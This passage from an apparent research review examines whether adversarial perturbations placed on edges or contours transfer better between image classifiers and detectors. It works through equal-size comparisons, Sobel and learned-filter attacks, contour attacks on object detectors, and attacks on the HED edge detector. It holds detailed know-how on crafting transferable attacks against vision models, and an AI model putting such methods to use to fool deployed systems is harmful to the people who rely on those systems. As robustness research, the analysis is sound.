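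The link between shape bias and transfer is more plausible if "shape" means arrangements of edges a few dozen pixels across. But shuffling tiles breaks up textures such as brickwork and leopard spots as well as object parts such as ears and wheels, and blurring softens both, so we can't tell from either kind of experiment whether the edges that matter are contours.

The preference for texture may weaken the shape-bias explanation more than it first appears to. Dependence on shape matters for an attack that only removes evidence, but an attack that changes a network's answer usually has to add evidence for a wrong class too. The added evidence then conflicts with the original cues that remain in the image. Most ImageNet-trained networks favour texture when shape and texture conflict and both cues are strong and visible. The cue-conflict experiment did not test faint perturbations, but if networks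 respond to them in the same way, false texture should override true shape more easily than false shape overrides true texture.

Transfer also requires both networks to rely on local shape, and networks vary greatly in how much they do. EfficientNet and the basic ResNet-50 keep about a quarter of their accuracy under the 6 by 6 shuffle, while ConvNeXt keeps 61% and ViT 64%. If local shape carried perturbations from one network to another, those computed on a basic ResNet-50 should work better on EfficientNet than on ConvNeXt, and about equally well on ConvNeXt and ViT. The transfer rates that Wang, Zheng and colleagues measured for ordinary PGD do not fit the second part of this prediction well, because perturbations computed on a ResNet-50 fooled ConvNeXt-B almost three times as often as ViT-B. This only hints that a shared architecture contributes something that shared reliance on shape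 does not, since those perturbations were not aimed at edges and the networks were not the same versions.

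## Do perturbations placed on edges transfer better than others of the same size?

A search found no experiments on image classifiers that directly compare the transfer of perturbations on edges with that of same-sized perturbations elsewhere. The closest is an experiment on object detectors, in which perturbations on contours mostly transferred better than other patterns with as many pixels. The evidence for classifiers is indirect and mixed. Convolutional networks depend heavily on fine edge structure, but that doesn't imply that perturbations on edges transfer better.

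### What counts as the same size

An attack on edges needs a mask, which marks the pixels it may change. Suppose the mask covers a fraction p of an image with n colour values. A perturbation that moves every value by ε has an L2 norm of ε√n, and one that moves only the masked values by ε′ has a norm of ε′√(pn). The two are equal when

ε′ = ε / √p

If edges cover a tenth of the image and the whole-image attack has ε = 8, the edge-placed attack may move each value by about 25 levels. (The 22.6 levels in the four-pixel example came from the same formula, with p = 0.5 and ε = 16.)

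Two perturbations can be matched in size by ε or by L2 norm, and either choice biases the comparison. If ε is the same, the edge-placed attack changes only a tenth of the pixels, which reduces transfer. *Transferable Sparse Adversarial Attack* (2021) limited each value to a change of 10 levels, used Inception-v3 as the surrogate, and found that transfer fell as the attack changed fewer pixels. At one setting, though, its sparse attack transferred about as well as two attacks that change nearly every pixel, so many of the changes in an ordinary perturbation are unnecessary. If the L2 norms are the same instead, the edge-placed attack can change each value by 25 levels, well above the 16 that most transfer studies allow, and may then succeed by visibly altering the outline.

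Comparing two masks of equal area at the same ε avoids this problem, because the two perturbations then have the same size by either measure.

### Why an edge mask might help

A first-order approximation shows what an edge mask could change. The attack moves each masked value by ε in the direction that raises the surrogate's loss. This raises the target's loss wherever the two networks' gradients have the same sign, and lowers it wherever they differ:

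change in the target's loss ≈ ε · Σ |gᵢ| · sᵢ

The sum runs over the masked values. Here gᵢ is the target's gradient at value i, and sᵢ is +1 if the surrogate's gradient has the same sign there and −1 if it has the opposite sign.

A perturbation under an edge mask can therefore transfer better than one under another mask of the same area if the target is more sensitive at edges (larger |gᵢ|), if the two networks agree more often there (more values with sᵢ = +1), or both.

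| | On edges (10% of values) | Elsewhere (90% of values) |
|---|---|---|
| Average size of the target's gradient | 3 | 1 |
| Share of values where the signs agree | 60% | 55% |
| Average of sᵢ | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Average contribution per value, at ε = 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

The edge mask has six times the effect of an equally large mask elsewhere, with a factor of three coming from sensitivity and a factor of two from agreement. The last row assumes that gradient size and agreement are unrelated within each region.

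Whether a perturbation limited to edges has a larger effect than one covering the whole image depends on whether the two have the same ε or the same L2 norm. Here, the average contribution over all values is 0.15. The edge mask has only 40% of the whole-image effect at the same ε, but about 26% more effect at the same L2 norm. In general, an edge mask covering a tenth of the image has the larger effect at equal L2 norm only if its average contribution per value is more than 3.2 times the whole-image average. At equal ε, it has the larger effect only if the perturbation outside the mask lowers the target's loss on balance.

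The shape explanation requires the two networks to agree at edges, not just to be sensitive there. Sensitivity alone would help an attack computed on the target itself just as much, so it would explain little about why perturbations transfer. An experimenter can separate the two causes by also computing the masked attack on the target. Every sign then agrees, so the effect of this direct attack depends only on sensitivity, and dividing the transferred effect by the direct effect gives a measure of agreement.

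Both causes matter for transfer in general. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) compared classifiers of handwritten 8s and 9s, and found that perturbations computed on two classifiers were more similar when the classifiers' gradients were better aligned. It adds that alignment is only a relative measure, because transfer also depends on the size of the target's gradients.

*Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022) tested the effect of gradient size with ResNet, VGG-16 and Inception-v3 networks as surrogates. Adversarial images with larger gradients on the target tended to transfer better with all nine attack methods. However, the paper measured these gradients on the finished adversarial images. A network's loss gradient usually grows once its answer becomes wrong, so part of this correlation may be a result of successful transfer.

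The first-order formula also becomes less reliable as an attack proceeds. *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay* (2023) tracked tens of pairs of networks during I-FGSM and reports that the surrogate's and target's gradients may become less similar after the first few steps. Networks with similar gradients at the edges of the original photograph might therefore have dissimilar ones there by the tenth step. All of these measurements cover whole images, so they don't show whether gradients are more similar at edges.

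### What a proper test would need

A test on classifiers would need at least three comparison masks:

- A random mask with as many pixels as the edge mask shows whether the choice of pixels matters at all. Scattered dots also differ from edges in that they don't form thin connected lines, so an edge mask taken from a different photograph would be a better control.
- The complement of the edge mask contains everything that is not an edge. If edges cover a tenth of the image, the complement is nine times as large, and an equal L2 norm allows it about 8.4 levels per value when the whole-image limit is 8. A random tenth of the image drawn from the complement allows a comparison at equal area.
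- A texture-only mask covers edges inside surfaces, such as a zebra's stripes, and leaves out the outline.

Only the comparison with the texture-only mask tests the shape explanation, which requires perturbations on contours to transfer better than those on texture edges. The attack should also apply the mask from its first step. Cutting a finished whole-image perturbation down to its edge pixels would understate how well edge perturbations transfer, because the attack optimized the changes to those pixels jointly with the changes that were removed.

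(An edge-detector attack is a different matter, because it aims to spoil an edge detector's output and may change any pixel to do so.)

### Damaging edges without a gradient

Warnecke and Rieck (2026) come close to an equal-size comparison in *Almost for Free*. They noticed that maps of the pixels that influence a classifier's answer often look like the output of an edge detector. Under certain conditions, such maps equal the network's gradient. They therefore asked whether an attacker could use an edge map instead of the gradient, without computing anything on the network.

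Their attack applies a Sobel filter, which measures how sharply brightness changes across each pixel horizontally and vertically and combines the two into one magnitude. It multiplies the result by a strength μ and subtracts it from all three colour channels, which darkens the edges. As a baseline, they subtracted random noise from every pixel. They adjusted its strength until both attacks had the same peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR):

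PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(255² / average squared change per value)

A lower PSNR means a larger perturbation, and equal PSNR means equal L2 norm. A PSNR of 30 means a typical change of about 8 levels per value, and a PSNR of 20 means about 25 levels. Moving every value by 16 levels gives a PSNR of 24.

The experiment measured how often the edge attack and noise changed the answers of VGG-13, ResNet-50 and Inception-v3 on 5,000 photographs. At equal PSNR, the edge attack changed fewer answers than noise on VGG-13, about as many on ResNet-50 and slightly more on Inception-v3. If the networks were especially vulnerable at edges, the edge attack should have beaten noise on all three.

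Warnecke and Rieck warn that the noise changes every pixel, while the edge attack changes only a small fraction of them. This affects visibility, but it also means that, at equal L2 norm, the edge attack changes those pixels much more than the noise does. The noise baseline may also be weak. Warnecke and Rieck took the absolute value of Gaussian noise before subtracting it, so that both attacks only darken the image. About 64% of the squared L2 norm of such noise is uniform darkening, which networks probably tolerate fairly well. Noise that brightens some pixels and darkens others might have beaten the edge attack by more.

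The result does not rule out an advantage for edges in ordinary attacks, because this attack uses no surrogate and does not try to choose the right sign for each pixel. Adding the edge map worked almost as well as subtracting it. If the map resembled the gradient, one of these should have raised the loss and the other lowered it. The attack seems to work by altering edges crudely, without following the gradient, so the experiment measures how well networks tolerate such changes, not whether their gradients agree at edges.

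### Filters trained to deceive

Warnecke and Rieck then replaced the Sobel filter with one that they trained to cause mistakes. A filter here is a small grid of weights k, and the perturbation at each pixel is a weighted sum of that pixel and its neighbours:

x' = x + x ∗ k

They adjusted the weights to raise one network's loss over up to 3,000 training images, and penalized large weights to limit the size of the perturbation. At a PSNR of 20, training on 100 images raised the success rate on VGG from the Sobel attack's 27% to 56%. With 1,000 images, the rate doubled on ResNet and tripled on Inception.

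To test transfer, they applied each 3 by 3 filter to the networks it was not trained on. The table gives each filter's success as a percentage of the success of the filter trained on the attacked network.

| Filter trained on | Network attacked | Relative success at PSNR 20 (%) | Relative success at PSNR 30 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | ResNet | 102 | 98 |
| VGG | Inception | 96 | 102 |
| ResNet | VGG | 93 | 50 |
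| ResNet | Inception | 82 | 51 |
| Inception | VGG | 86 | 91 |
| Inception | ResNet | 69 | 75 |

On average, a transferred filter fools a network 88% as often as the network's own filter does at a PSNR of 20, and 78% as often at a PSNR of 30. The VGG filter reaches 102% on ResNet at a PSNR of 20, probably because its perturbation is slightly larger. These percentages are relative, so they don't show how strong each attack is. The Inception filter fools ResNet almost three times as often as it fools Inception, but that is still only 69% of the rate of ResNet's own filter.

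These perturbations transfer well, but their placement on edges may contribute little. A 3 by 3 filter for three colour channels has 27 weights, and Warnecke and Rieck point out that so few weights can hardly encode anything specific to one network. They did not test a similarly simple perturbation that ignored edges, which might transfer just as well.

It is also doubtful that the learned filters mainly disturb contours. One filter trained on ResNet has a weight of −1 in the centre, about 0.8 at the four sides and about −0.53 at the four corners. If pixels alternate in a checkerboard between +a and −a relative to the local average, the filter's output is about 6.3a in size, ignoring a small shift that depends on overall brightness. With the same contrast, the output is only about 0.6a at a straight vertical edge and 2.1a at a diagonal edge. This filter therefore adds most to single-pixel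 detail, which is more typical of rough surfaces than of outlines.

The wrong answers also suggest that the attacks work through texture. For a 5 by 5 filter trained on ResNet, 39.1% of the successful attacks at a PSNR of 30 produced the answer "window screen", compared with the 0.1% expected if answers were spread evenly over the 1,000 classes. "Spider web", "harp" and "shopping basket" were also among the five most common answers, though at 1% or less each. All four objects typically have fine repeated lines. The most likely explanation is that the filter covers the image with a mesh-like pattern, and ResNet classifies the image by that pattern instead of the object's outline.

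At a PSNR of 20, "window screen" dropped out of the top five, and "swing" (20.1%) and "mountain bike" (10.4%) ranked highest. These are less obviously textures, although both objects have thin lines. Warnecke and Rieck give these figures only for ResNet. If the same filter also made VGG and Inception classify images as "window screen", that would be fairly strong evidence that a shared response to texture explains why the perturbation transfers.

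The preprint looks unfinished, which is a reason not to rely on its absolute numbers. The success rate of 3 by 3 filters is 30% to 80% in the abstract and 45% to 94% in the introduction, and the conclusion mentions rates above 90%. The preprint also has the placeholders "X" and "Y" where the number of different wrong answers should be.

### Attacks that use edges for other purposes

Several attacks on classifiers do direct their changes by edges or contours, but for reasons other than transfer.

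Bassett, Graves and Reilly (2020), in *Color and Edge-Aware Adversarial Image Perturbations*, wanted perturbations that people would not notice. Small changes are easier to see in a smooth sky than in rippling water, so their attack uses a Sobel filter to give each pixel a weight w between 0 and 1. It then changes each pixel by at most αw, where α sets the overall strength. It also measures changes in a colour space where distances roughly match perceived differences.

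On 100 photographs that Inception-v3 classified correctly, the colour method alone fooled the network every time. With edge weighting added, it succeeded on 91%, both when any wrong answer counted and when the attack had to produce the answer "coffee mug". The edge-weighted attack failed by both criteria on only 3% of the photographs. Restricting the perturbation to edges therefore somewhat lowered the success rate on the network that the attack had full access to, though the perturbations were not exactly equal in size, because Bassett and colleagues chose α separately for each method.

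In one of Bassett and colleagues' two example images, a photograph of a submarine, the edge-weighted perturbation had an L2 norm of 3.77, almost the same as FGSM's 3.82, but its absolute changes added up to 987 instead of 1,558. Squaring the ratio of the sum to the L2 norm gives a rough count of how many values account for most of the perturbation. By that count, the edge-weighted attack used about two-fifths as many values as FGSM, with larger changes to each. An automatic score of image quality also changed least under the edge-weighted attack. Bassett and colleagues did not test whether the perturbations transfer, so these results only show how visible and concentrated they are.

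*FineFool* likewise aims for smaller perturbations on a network whose weights the attacker knows. It takes the output of an early layer, weights its channels and pixels by how well they match the image, and uses the resulting map to steer the perturbation towards the object's contour. It claims a smaller perturbation at a similar success rate and better resistance to defences that filter the input, since removing the perturbation would also remove much of the contour. It does not present better transfer as a contribution, and says that perturbations computed with full access to a network tend to transfer weakly.

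According to the paper, ordinary perturbations gather near contours because the background mostly disappears as the image passes through the network, while the detail around the object survives. In the formula above, this would mean greater sensitivity near contours. If most networks share this property, an edge mask would help transfer somewhat even if their gradients agreed no more often near contours than elsewhere. However, the only evidence that perturbations gather there is a set of example images, where it is hard to separate the outline from the texture next to it.

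Swaminathan and Akgün (2025), in *Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks in Low-Query Black-Box Settings*, protect edges instead of perturbing them. Their attacker can only submit images to a network and read the labels it returns. The attack starts from an image of the class the attacker wants the network to output, such as a bee-eater, and blends it towards another photograph, such as one of a spoonbill, for as long as the label stays "bee-eater". A mask protects the bee-eater's edges, so the blending mostly changes smooth regions.

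In tests on ResNet-50, ResNet-101, VGG-16 and a vision transformer, the attack needed an average of 251 queries to remove 60% of the distance between the two images, while the next fastest method needed 845. This fits the idea that edges carry much of the evidence for a class in all four networks. But Swaminathan and Akgün compared their attack with other query-based attacks, which move through the space of images differently, and not with the same blending without a mask. The changes are also large. On ResNet-50, the typical image after 500 queries still differed from the spoonbill photograph by about 31 levels per value. And the attack does not involve transfer, since it queries the network it is meant to fool.

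Xu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting the Targeted Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, measure the transfer of an attack that uses an image's salient region, the part that contributes most to the network's answer. They find this region with a heatmap, enlarge it and take random crops from it. They then search for one perturbation that produces the desired wrong label on both the original image and the crops. At each step, they also switch off some of the surrogate network's strongest internal features so that the perturbation does not rely on only a few of them.

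With ResNet-50 as the surrogate and ε = 16, an attack that takes random crops from the salient region reached success rates of up to 81.5% on DenseNet-121 and 13.4% on Inception-v3, compared with 33.5% and 2.3% for a standard attack. An earlier method that takes random crops from the whole image reached 52.5% and 4.2%. The gap between the two crop-based methods can't be credited to the salient region alone, because only the newer one also switches off features. More importantly, the perturbation still covers the entire image. The salient region only determines which extra images the attack uses to compute the perturbation, so the experiment shows little about where a perturbation should go.

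### Contours in object detectors

The direct evidence for contours comes from *To Make Yourself Invisible with Adversarial Semantic Contours*, which presents an attack on object detectors. The attack limits how many pixels change but lets each take any value, so its perturbations are conspicuous patterns.

Before testing transfer, the paper compared three areas of each image with the same number of changed pixels: the object's contour, its inside and its surroundings. The comparison covered 500 images and nine detectors, and the attack computed each perturbation on the same detector it was tested on. The score measures how much the perturbation raised the probability of a wrong output, from 0 for the least effective area in the image to 100 for the most effective. Averaged over the nine detectors, the surroundings scored 9.9, the inside 20.5 and the contour 23.6.

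Perturbations on the contour were more effective than those inside the object on every detector, by 0.3 to 5.0 points. But moving the perturbation from the background onto the object gained over three times as much on average as moving it from the inside to the contour. The attack had full access to each detector, so these scores measure only sensitivity to the perturbations, not transfer.

The transfer test used perturbations computed on two sets of three detectors and applied them to 15 others. The comparison patterns were one square patch, four patches, two kinds of grid, and strips that follow the parts of the object. The table shows the published detection rates averaged over the 15 detectors, with lower rates meaning better transfer.

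| Pattern | Objects still detected, first set of surrogates (%) | Objects still detected, second set of surrogates (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 94.5 | 94.5 |
| One patch | 90.7 | 92.6 |
| Four patches | 88.2 | 91.7 |
| Small grid | 83.4 | 88.6 |
| 2 × 2 grid | 79.9 | 85.8 |
| Strips | 79.9 | 87.6 |
| Contour | 72.2 | 82.1 |

The contour pattern did best on all 15 detectors with the second set of surrogates and on 14 with the first, where strips worked better on CornerNet. However, much of its advantage over a single patch does not come from following the object's outline. With the first set of surrogates, a single patch lowered the detection rate by 3.8 points, a 2 × 2 grid that ignores the object's shape lowered it by 14.6, and a contour lowered it by 22.3. Thin, spread-out patterns seem to transfer better than compact ones regardless of where they are placed.

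The remaining lead of 7.7 points with the first set and 3.7 with the second could come from either cause in the first-order formula. Contour patterns also did better than the other patterns on most of the detectors the attacker had full access to, so greater sensitivity at contours could produce at least part of the lead without any extra agreement between detectors. The transfer test also did not include a mask of texture edges or a mask of scattered pixels away from the outline.

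Scattered pixels would have been a demanding comparison, because they worked slightly better than the fixed contour in the tests with full access to the detector. When the attack could choose pixels anywhere in the image, DETR, a transformer-based detector, still detected 21.8% of people, and Faster R-CNN, a convolutional one, detected 8.8%. With the fixed contour, the rates were 25.3% and 9.7%. Choosing pixels near the contour and adjusting them further lowered the rates to 5.2% and 2.0%. The contour is evidently a good place to start, but an attack that doesn't use contours can find pixels that are about as useful.

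### Spreading the attack over the whole image

Zeng, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Everywhere Attack*, found that attacks that have to produce a particular wrong label transfer better when their effort is spread evenly across the image. If transfer depended on hitting a few decisive places, spreading the effort should make it worse. Their method divides the image into a 4 by 4 grid and picks nine of the 16 blocks at random at each step. It pads each block to full size with a neutral colour, then computes one perturbation that pushes the whole image and all nine blocks towards the same label. Every part of the image should then carry evidence for that label by itself.

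They added this procedure to six existing attacks and tested them on 1,000 images at ε = 16. The table shows the average success rate on four other networks for three of the attacks.

| Surrogate | Attack | Without spreading (%) | With spreading (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Cross-entropy | 21.1 | 36.8 |
| ResNet-50 | Logit | 38.6 | 49.7 |
| ResNet-50 | CFM | 60.9 | 69.8 |
| Inception-v3 | Cross-entropy | 1.5 | 6.0 |
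| Inception-v3 | Logit | 2.1 | 8.4 |
| Inception-v3 | CFM | 12.7 | 26.8 |

Cross-entropy is the ordinary training loss. The Logit attack directly raises the network's raw score for the desired label, and CFM mixes in features from other images while it computes the perturbation. Every version has the same ε and may change every pixel, so a larger perturbation budget does not explain the gains.

Zeng and colleagues attribute them to differences in which image regions matter to each network. The regions that matter for an image's true class tend to overlap between networks, but those that matter for the attack's target class differ widely. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, its important regions covered 38% of ResNet-50's under the ordinary attack and 65% when the attack was spread across the image.

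This suggests that the best place for a perturbation depends on the attacker's goal. An attack that only has to stop the network from giving the correct answer might work better if it concentrates on regions that all networks use, which could include edges. An attack that has to build up evidence for a particular wrong answer can't know where in the image the target network will respond to that evidence, so it benefits from perturbing more of the image.

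The experiment does not test the effect of edges, because every block contains some and the perturbation within a block might still concentrate on them. Part of the gain may also come from using ten versions of the image at each step instead of one. Varying the input is a well-known way to improve transfer, so a fairer baseline would have used ten randomly altered copies of the whole image.

Another of their experiments bears more directly on whether a perturbation has to follow the edges of a photograph. They computed perturbations from a plain grey image, which has no edges, and added each one unchanged to 1,000 photographs. With the Logit attack and spreading, perturbations computed on VGG-16 produced the desired label on 70.5% of the photographs, averaged over 100 labels, compared with 25.1% for those computed on ResNet-50. When they used an adversarially trained ResNet-50, the perturbation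 for "chickadee" contained several small, recognisable birds. Such a perturbation has its own edges and shapes, which need not line up with those of the photograph. But these success rates measure transfer between photographs, and don't show that the same perturbations would fool a different network.

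## Why do attacks on an edge detector also fool image classifiers?

Cosgrove and Yuille found that perturbations computed to spoil an edge detector's output more than halved the accuracy of ResNet-50, an image classifier with a different design. But their edge detector is a retrained ImageNet classifier, so the result may be ordinary transfer between classifiers rather than evidence that classifiers depend on edges. Their one test of shape bias mostly counted against it as an explanation for the transfer.

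### How the edge detector works

HED (holistically-nested edge detection) takes a photograph and gives each pixel a probability of lying on an edge. Xie and Tu (2015), in *Holistically-Nested Edge Detection*, built it from VGG-16 by removing the last layers, which turn features into class labels, and adding outputs that produce an edge map at each of five depths. Each value in the shallowest map depends on a patch of the image 5 pixels wide, and the patches for the deeper maps are 14, 40, 92 and 196 pixels wide. The network also learns a weighted combination of the five maps, and the final output averages this combination with the five maps.

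Xie and Tu trained HED by fine-tuning VGG-16's pretrained weights on BSDS500, a set of 500 photographs with hand-drawn boundaries. They counted a pixel as an edge only if at least three people had marked it. This rule probably leaves out most edges inside textures, so HED comes closer to detecting contours than a Sobel filter does.

The usual score for edge detectors is

F = 2PR / (P + R)

where P is the share of the detector's edge pixels that people also marked, and R is the share of people's edge pixels that the detector found. HED scored 0.782 in Xie and Tu's tests, close to the 0.80 that people reach. The Canny detector, a classic method that involves no learning, scored 0.600. HED's first map alone scored 0.595, so it presumably marks a good deal of texture too.

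### Four attack goals

An edge detector produces a whole map instead of one label, so an attacker has to decide what the wrong map should look like. Cosgrove and Yuille tried four goals:

- The untargeted attack raises the detector's loss on the true edge map.
- Suppression aims for a map with no edges.
- Edge creation aims for a map with edges everywhere.
- Inversion aims for edges where there are none, and for none where there are some.

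The loss for a single map is

L = −½ Σ log pᵢ − ½ Σ log(1 − pᵢ)

The first sum runs over the pixels that are edges in the chosen map, and the second over all the others. pᵢ is HED's predicted probability of an edge at pixel i. HED's training weights the two sums unequally to compensate for edges being rare. With that weighting, the loss on a map consisting only of edges is always zero, so an attack meant to create edges would have no gradient. Cosgrove and Yuille therefore weighted both sums equally.

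The goals push on different parts of the map. HED computes each probability from a raw score a, with p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵃ). Differentiating the loss with respect to a shows how strongly each goal pushes on a pixel's score (leaving out the factor of ½):

| Goal | Direction of the push | Strength of the push | Strongest at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppression | Down everywhere | p | Detected edges |
| Edge creation | Up everywhere | 1 − p | Places without a detected edge |
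| Inversion | Down on edges, up elsewhere | p on edges, 1 − p elsewhere | Pixels the detector still gets right |
| Untargeted | Down on edges, up elsewhere | 1 − p on edges, p elsewhere | Pixels the detector already gets wrong |

Suppressing edges mainly affects existing edges, while creating new ones mainly affects the rest of the image, since about 90% of the pixels in hand-drawn edge maps are not edges.

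The four goals describe changes to HED's output, but none of them confines the perturbation to edges. Cosgrove and Yuille used MI-FGSM with ten steps of 2 levels, a decay factor of 0.5 and ε = 16. Each step uses only the sign of the accumulated gradient, so it changes a pixel in a smooth sky as much as one on an outline. These experiments therefore can't show whether edges are the best place for a perturbation.

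On the 200 test photographs of BSDS500, HED scored 0.775 before the attacks. Inversion lowered the score to 0.312, the untargeted attack to 0.545, suppression to 0.573 and edge creation to 0.580. Inversion probably works best because it keeps targeting pixels that are still right, while much of the untargeted attack acts on pixels that are already wrong. For the other goals, HED's raw output changed more than the scores reflect, because averaging the maps and thinning the detected lines before scoring removed part of the damage.

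The attacks mostly failed to hide clear edges, such as the high-contrast leg of a buffalo. They did better on boundaries that take more context to find, such as the one between a mountain and the sky. So even an attack designed to remove edges, with full access to the detector, has trouble hiding a strong outline with a small perturbation.

Creating edges is easier. At ε = 8, one perturbation made HED output an arbitrary pattern that Cosgrove and Yuille had chosen. It also changed VGG-16's classification of the photograph from "bighorn sheep" to "Indian elephant".

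### Transfer to ImageNet classifiers

Cosgrove and Yuille then computed perturbations on HED for ImageNet's validation photographs and tested them on six classifiers. ImageNet has no hand-drawn edge maps, so they used HED's output as the true map when an attack needed one. The table gives the percentage of photographs that each classifier labelled correctly at ε = 16. To improve transfer, the attack in the last column also has a 50% chance at each step of shrinking the image to a random size and padding it with black.

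| Classifier | No attack | Untargeted | Suppression | Inversion | Edge creation | Edge creation with resizing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 71.3 | 25.2 | 26.6 | 15.3 | 15.9 | 14.3 |
| ResNet-18 | 68.9 | 36.7 | 36.5 | 29.4 | 30.3 | 28.7 |
| ResNet-34 | 72.8 | 43.9 | 43.4 | 35.6 | 36.4 | 34.5 |
| ResNet-50 | 75.6 | 46.2 | 45.5 | 36.8 | 37.2 | 35.0 |
| ResNet-101 | 77.1 | 50.4 | 49.7 | 41.1 | 42.3 | 40.6 |
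| ResNet-152 | 78.0 | 53.4 | 53.1 | 45.1 | 45.9 | 43.7 |

Edge creation with resizing transferred best, or very nearly best, to every classifier. Under this attack, VGG-16 lost 80% of its accuracy, ResNet-50 lost 54%, and ResNet-152, the deepest network, lost 44%.

Inversion and edge creation, which adds false edges, did more harm than suppression, which weakens true ones, on all six classifiers. If transfer came from damage to the outlines that networks share, suppression should have done well, because it acts most strongly on existing edges.

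Perturbation size may explain part of the difference. All the attacks have the same per-pixel limit, but they don't change every pixel by the maximum amount. Cosgrove and Yuille measured the L2 norm of the perturbations on BSDS500 as a share of the image's norm. It was largest for the two goals that transferred best, inversion (10.7%) and edge creation (10.6%), compared with 9.6% for suppression and 9.0% for the untargeted attack.

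### Shuffled pixels and ordinary attacks

Cosgrove and Yuille also shuffled the pixels of the edge-creation perturbations to see whether the amount of change alone was harmful. For comparison, they computed ordinary MI-FGSM perturbations on VGG-16 and ResNet-34, using the same settings but replacing the edge loss with the classification loss. The table again gives the percentage of correct labels.

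| Perturbation | VGG-16 | ResNet-18 | ResNet-34 | ResNet-50 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3 | 68.9 | 72.8 | 75.6 | 78.0 |
| Edge creation on HED | 15.9 | 30.3 | 36.4 | 37.2 | 45.9 |
| The same, shuffled | 65.1 | 64.3 | 69.0 | 71.4 | 74.9 |
| MI-FGSM on VGG-16 | 2.3 | 64.0 | 68.5 | 71.4 | 74.9 |
| MI-FGSM on ResNet-34 | 65.8 | 59.8 | 0.5 | 67.9 | 72.0 |

Shuffling removed most of the harm. For ResNet-50, the loss shrank from 38 points to 4. The control follows Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017), who permuted the rows and columns of their perturbations in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection* and found almost no effect remained. So the arrangement of the perturbation matters, but the control doesn't show that edges are the part of the arrangement that matters. Shuffling destroys every kind of arrangement, so it would also make a perturbation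 of fur-like texture or broad patches of colour harmless.

The ordinary attacks hardly transferred at all, and Cosgrove and Yuille conclude that attacks on edge detection transfer unusually well, but the comparison looks unreliable. The VGG-16 attack did about as much harm to the ResNets as shuffled noise did, while other studies report very different results for the same attack. *Feature Importance-aware Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (2021) used MI-FGSM on VGG-16 with ε = 16 and ten steps, and fooled ResNet-50 on 89.3% of images and ResNet-152 on 84.4%. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet classifiers and found that perturbations from VGG networks transferred better than those from other networks.

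The 2021 experiments had a different set-up, with a decay factor of 1, steps of 1.6 levels, 1,000 images and other copies of the networks. These differences seem far too small to explain why the same kind of attack fooled ResNet-50 nine times in ten in one paper and reduced its accuracy by only 6% in the other. An error in the comparison attacks is more likely, although the published numbers aren't enough to identify it.

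In the 2021 figures, an ordinary attack on VGG-16 leaves ResNet-50 with roughly 11% accuracy, while edge creation on HED leaves it with 37%. If these figures are typical, attacks on the edge detector transfer considerably worse than attacks on the classifier it came from.

### A retrained classifier

A simple explanation for why the attacks transfer at all is that HED began as an image classifier. Xie and Tu retrained VGG-16 for only 10,000 steps, at a very low learning rate, on 200 photographs and their rotated and mirrored copies, so the features in its inner layers probably stayed fairly close to those of the original. A perturbation that disturbs HED's features would then disturb VGG-16's as well, and would transfer to the ResNets like any other perturbation computed on an ImageNet classifier.

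The results fit this account. VGG-16 lost far more accuracy than any ResNet, as Cosgrove and Yuille expected given the design and weights it shares with the edge detector. Xie and colleagues had seen a similar pattern when they applied perturbations computed on object detectors to a segmentation network, which labels every pixel with the object it belongs to. The segmentation network was built on VGG-16. Perturbations from a detector also built on VGG-16 lowered the segmentation score from 54.9 to 43.1, while those from a detector with another design lowered it only to 51.9.

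Cosgrove and Yuille also attacked HED's five maps one at a time, using edge creation with resizing. The table shows the remaining accuracy in percent.

| Map attacked | Width of the patch behind each value (pixels) | VGG-16 | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 39.0 | 46.4 | 52.3 | 58.8 |
| Second | 14 | 25.7 | 40.2 | 47.1 | 54.8 |
| Third | 40 | 17.4 | 32.9 | 38.9 | 46.8 |
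| Fourth | 92 | 20.9 | 34.6 | 40.9 | 50.0 |
| Fifth | 196 | 22.9 | 36.4 | 44.0 | 52.0 |
| All together | | 14.3 | 28.7 | 35.0 | 43.7 |

Attacking the third map transferred best to every classifier except ResNet-34, where attacking the fourth was very slightly better. The third map is computed from the VGG-16 layer conv3_3, where each unit covers a patch 40 pixels wide. That is about the scale of an ear or a wheel, so the result could mean that classifiers share a dependence on local shape. But the same result would be expected even if edges played no role, because *Enhancing Cross-task Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Dispersion Reduction* (2019) found that attacks on this layer transferred best even when they aimed only to even out its activity.

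(Which map matters most to HED itself is unclear. Cosgrove and Yuille write that attacking the first map damages edge detection least, but the scores in their own plot are 0.32 for the first map and 0.37 for the fourth and fifth, which would make the first the most damaging.)

One could separate the two explanations by repeating the attacks on an edge detector that had never been a classifier, or by retraining VGG-16 for another per-pixel task, such as estimating depth, and attacking that. If perturbations made against the retrained model transferred just as well, the edge goal would not explain the transfer.

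### Segmentation, and transfer in the other direction

The perturbations also affected DeepLabv3+, a segmentation network. Its score is the overlap between the predicted and true regions divided by their combined area, averaged over the classes. On PASCAL VOC 2012 photographs, the score fell from 82.2% to 55.3% under edge creation, 64.8% under the untargeted attack and 68.1% under suppression. With shuffled edge-creation perturbations, it was 77.5%. Random resizing, which had slightly strengthened the attacks on classifiers, weakened them here.

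Edge creation lowered DeepLabv3+'s score by a third and ResNet-50's accuracy by half. The smaller drop for DeepLabv3+ is mildly surprising if the perturbations work by damaging contours, since a segmentation network has to find where each object ends. But the two measures are hard to compare, because a predicted region can overlap the true one well even when its border is ragged.

Attacks on classifiers also transfer to segmentation networks. In *Enhancing Cross-task Black-Box Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Dispersion Reduction*, Lu, Jia and colleagues (2019) ran ordinary MI-FGSM on VGG-16 at ε = 16. The attack lowered the score of DeepLabv3, an earlier version of the network, to 36.2% on images from the same collection. They used 20 steps, twice as many as Cosgrove and Yuille, so the results are only loosely comparable. Still, this suggests that an attack does not need to target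 edges to transfer from VGG-16 to segmentation.

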